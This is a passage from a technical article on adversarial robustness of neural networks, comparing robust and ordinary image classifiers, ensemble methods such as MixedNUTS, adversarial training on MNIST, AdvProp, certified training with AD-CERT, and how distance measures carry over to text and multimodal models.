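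| Network | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (pre-activation version) | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

The third network has about seven times as many weights as the second, and its test accuracy is 1.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.5 points higher. The last network has about 50% more weights than the third, with almost no improvement. A larger network also needs more computation every time someone uses it, whereas generated images add computation only during training.

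RobustBench does not report adversarial distances, but Scionis and colleagues report Defense Optimality Index scores, which give relative distances because the ratio of two models' scores equals the ratio of their average distances. On CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, a model from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the study behind the networks trained with 20 and 50 million generated images, scores 83.7%, while an older adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 62.5%. The newer model's average distance is therefore about 34% larger. Both L-infinity networks from that study are also more than five points more accurate than the ResNet-50, so among robust models, distance and accuracy have risen together with enough data and better training.

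Average distances also grow on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for newer network designs. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, one of the resulting models had 54.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity size of 4/255, compared with 33.1% for an older model by Engstrom and colleagues. The newer model's average distance is 65% larger in L-infinity and 2.3 times as large in L2, although both models trained only against L-infinity changes. These ratios can't be used to test the accuracy condition, because that requires a comparison with ordinary networks.

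Another ImageNet model has 54.1% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, practically the same as Singh's, but Singh's has a 12% larger average adversarial distance because its robust accuracy is higher at other perturbation sizes.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

Another way to recover accuracy is to average the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Give the robust network's probabilities a weight of w and the ordinary network's a weight of 1 − w. If the robust network favours its answer over every rival by at least m, the combined lead is at least

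wm − (1 − w),

even if an attacker makes the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class. The combined answer therefore cannot change while m is greater than (1 − w)/w. With w = 0.6, the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.67.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, averages the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, after reshaping the robust network's scores so that its confident answers count for more. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On unaltered images, the ordinary network can correct the robust one when the robust one has low confidence. Neither network needs further training.

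The table compares MixedNUTS with a single robust WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from its list of downloadable models on PyPI.

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single robust network | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single robust network | 75.22% | 42.66% |
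| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On both datasets, MixedNUTS loses about one point of robust accuracy and gains much more in test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is even more accurate than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. But that network is a weak baseline, because MixedNUTS includes a larger ordinary network, a ResNet-152, and a user who chose MixedNUTS would be giving up the accuracy of the ResNet-152 alone. Users also have to run two networks on every image.

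The average distance could fall by more than these figures suggest. Suppose the robust network's lead on an image shrinks linearly from 0.9 to zero as the change grows to 0.04. Its adversarial distance is 0.04, but with w = 0.6 the guarantee for the combination ends at about 0.010, where the lead drops below 0.67. The combination may still be right beyond that point, but only if the attacker fails to fool the ordinary network, and fooling it is usually easy. Robust accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) would not show a loss of distance on images that are still correct at that size or were already wrong there. Measuring the effect would require minimum-norm attacks on the combination and on each of its parts.

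Ding and colleagues also combined robust networks by taking a majority vote among five, trained at L-infinity sizes from 4/255 to 20/255. The vote had 87.4% test accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 46.5% for the single network trained at 8/255. They caution that their attacks on the vote may have been too weak, since researchers know less about attacking several networks at once.

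Standard attacks sometimes overestimate the robustness of networks with unusual designs. One WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench, which adds a component based on differential equations, had 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from a related network lowered it to 64.2%.

### When adversarial training does not reduce accuracy

On MNIST, the distances and accuracies that Ding and colleagues report include a range in which adversarial training costs nothing detectable:

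| Training | Test accuracy | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.21% | 1.57 |
| Fixed size 1.0, reached gradually | 99.39% | 1.88 |
| MMA, limit 2.0 | 99.27% | 2.15 |
| MMA, limit 4.0 | 98.71% | 2.67 |
| Fixed size 3.0 | 97.14% | 2.54 |
| Fixed size 4.0 | 93.41% | 2.53 |

MMA training with a limit of 2.0 increased the mean distance by 37%, and the network made six fewer errors on 10,000 images. The 95% interval rules out an accuracy loss of more than about 0.2 points, even if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Deep Defense achieved a similar gain in distance, 31%, on a comparable network under the same type of attack. A limit of 4.0 increased the distance by 70% but also increased errors by 63%. Raising the fixed size from 3.0 to 4.0 lowered accuracy by nearly four points without increasing the mean distance.

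The second row has the highest accuracy, but its lead of 18 images over ordinary training is only 1.5 standard errors. Accuracy improves more clearly when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues, who compared accuracy but not distance, found that adversarial training raised test accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, and that ordinary training overtook it as the sets grew. This is probably because the altered images act as extra examples, which help most when there are few real ones.

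The model list on PyPI includes a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% test accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5. The ordinary network of the same design has 94.78% test accuracy. Even the conservative interval for independent samples excludes a loss of more than about 0.2 points, so the robust network would meet a half-point limit on accuracy loss against this baseline. But it was trained on generated images in the 2023 study, and an ordinary network trained on the same images might also be more accurate.

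AdvProp, a method from 2019, uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ImageNet. It trains on both ordinary and adversarial images but gives each kind its own batch-normalisation layers, because adversarial images produce a different mean and spread inside the network and a shared layer would mix the two sets of statistics. At test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for ordinary images. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, by 0.7 points.

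The main AdvProp results are for accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and stylised photographs, not adversarial distance. The distance may not have grown in proportion to the training effort, because the network people use omits the layers that handled adversarial images. AdvProp is evidence that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy, but it does not show distance and accuracy rising together.

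### Certified training

Adversarial training makes attacks fail but does not make robustness easy to prove, so certified training aims for networks whose robustness a verifier can confirm. Most current methods use interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no change within the permitted size can cause an error.

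The ranges computed by interval arithmetic are often much too wide. Suppose two units copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so if the pixel can vary by 0.1 in either direction, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate with depth. Training on the worst case within the ranges therefore prepares the network for many outcomes that no real image could produce, which tends to reduce accuracy.

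AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced in June 2026, combines interval bounds with an adversarially trained "teacher" network. A second network of the same design, the student, sees an adversarial image and learns to give the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one. The training loss is

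(1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher) + α × (worst-case loss from the intervals).

The results below are for L-infinity changes, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with low-resolution images.

| Dataset and size | Teacher: test / robust accuracy | Student: test / robust accuracy | Student: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.25% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
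| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.85% / 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

For each teacher, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its time limit of 1,000 seconds. This does not mean the teachers have small adversarial distances, since AutoAttack finds more errors in the students than in the teachers in four of the five rows. The students' advantage is a narrow gap between their accuracy under attack and the accuracy a verifier can prove.

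The interval bounds account for the lost accuracy. When Melis and colleagues removed them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student matched its teacher's test accuracy of 88.64% and had slightly higher robust accuracy. With the bounds, test accuracy fell by more than nine points.

AD-CERT makes modest progress over earlier certified training. At 2/255, the previous best method had 64.60% certified accuracy and 81.55% test accuracy, so AD-CERT gains half a point of certified accuracy but loses 2.3 points of test accuracy. With 10,000 images, a gain that small could be due to chance. At 8/255, SortNet, a specialised design that limits how fast the scores can change, does better than AD-CERT on both measures, with 54.84% test accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy.

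Melis and colleagues report accuracy at fixed sizes and do not measure average distances. The binary search described earlier would give an average lower bound. Certified training should bring that bound closer to the average distance found by attacks, even when the training reduces the distance itself.

### Text and multimodal models

Average minimum perturbation is not a standard measure for language models. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text changes in whole characters or words. Researchers can count insertions, deletions and replacements, or use another model to estimate how much the meaning has changed. The two measures can give very different results, because adding the word "not" may reverse the correct answer, while rewriting a sentence may leave it the same.

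An open-ended reply also has no single correct class, so testers have to decide what counts as an error. Chatbot testers usually specify a kind of bad reply, such as harmful instructions, and report how often attacks produce it. This success rate depends on which changes the attacker may make, but it does not measure the smallest change that works.

Pixel distance still applies to the image input of models that take both images and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts open-ended replies into classes, such as harmful and harmless, so that smoothing can certify a radius for the reply's class, as it does for an image classifier's answer. This certified radius differs from average adversarial distance, which is the average of the smallest changes that attacks find.
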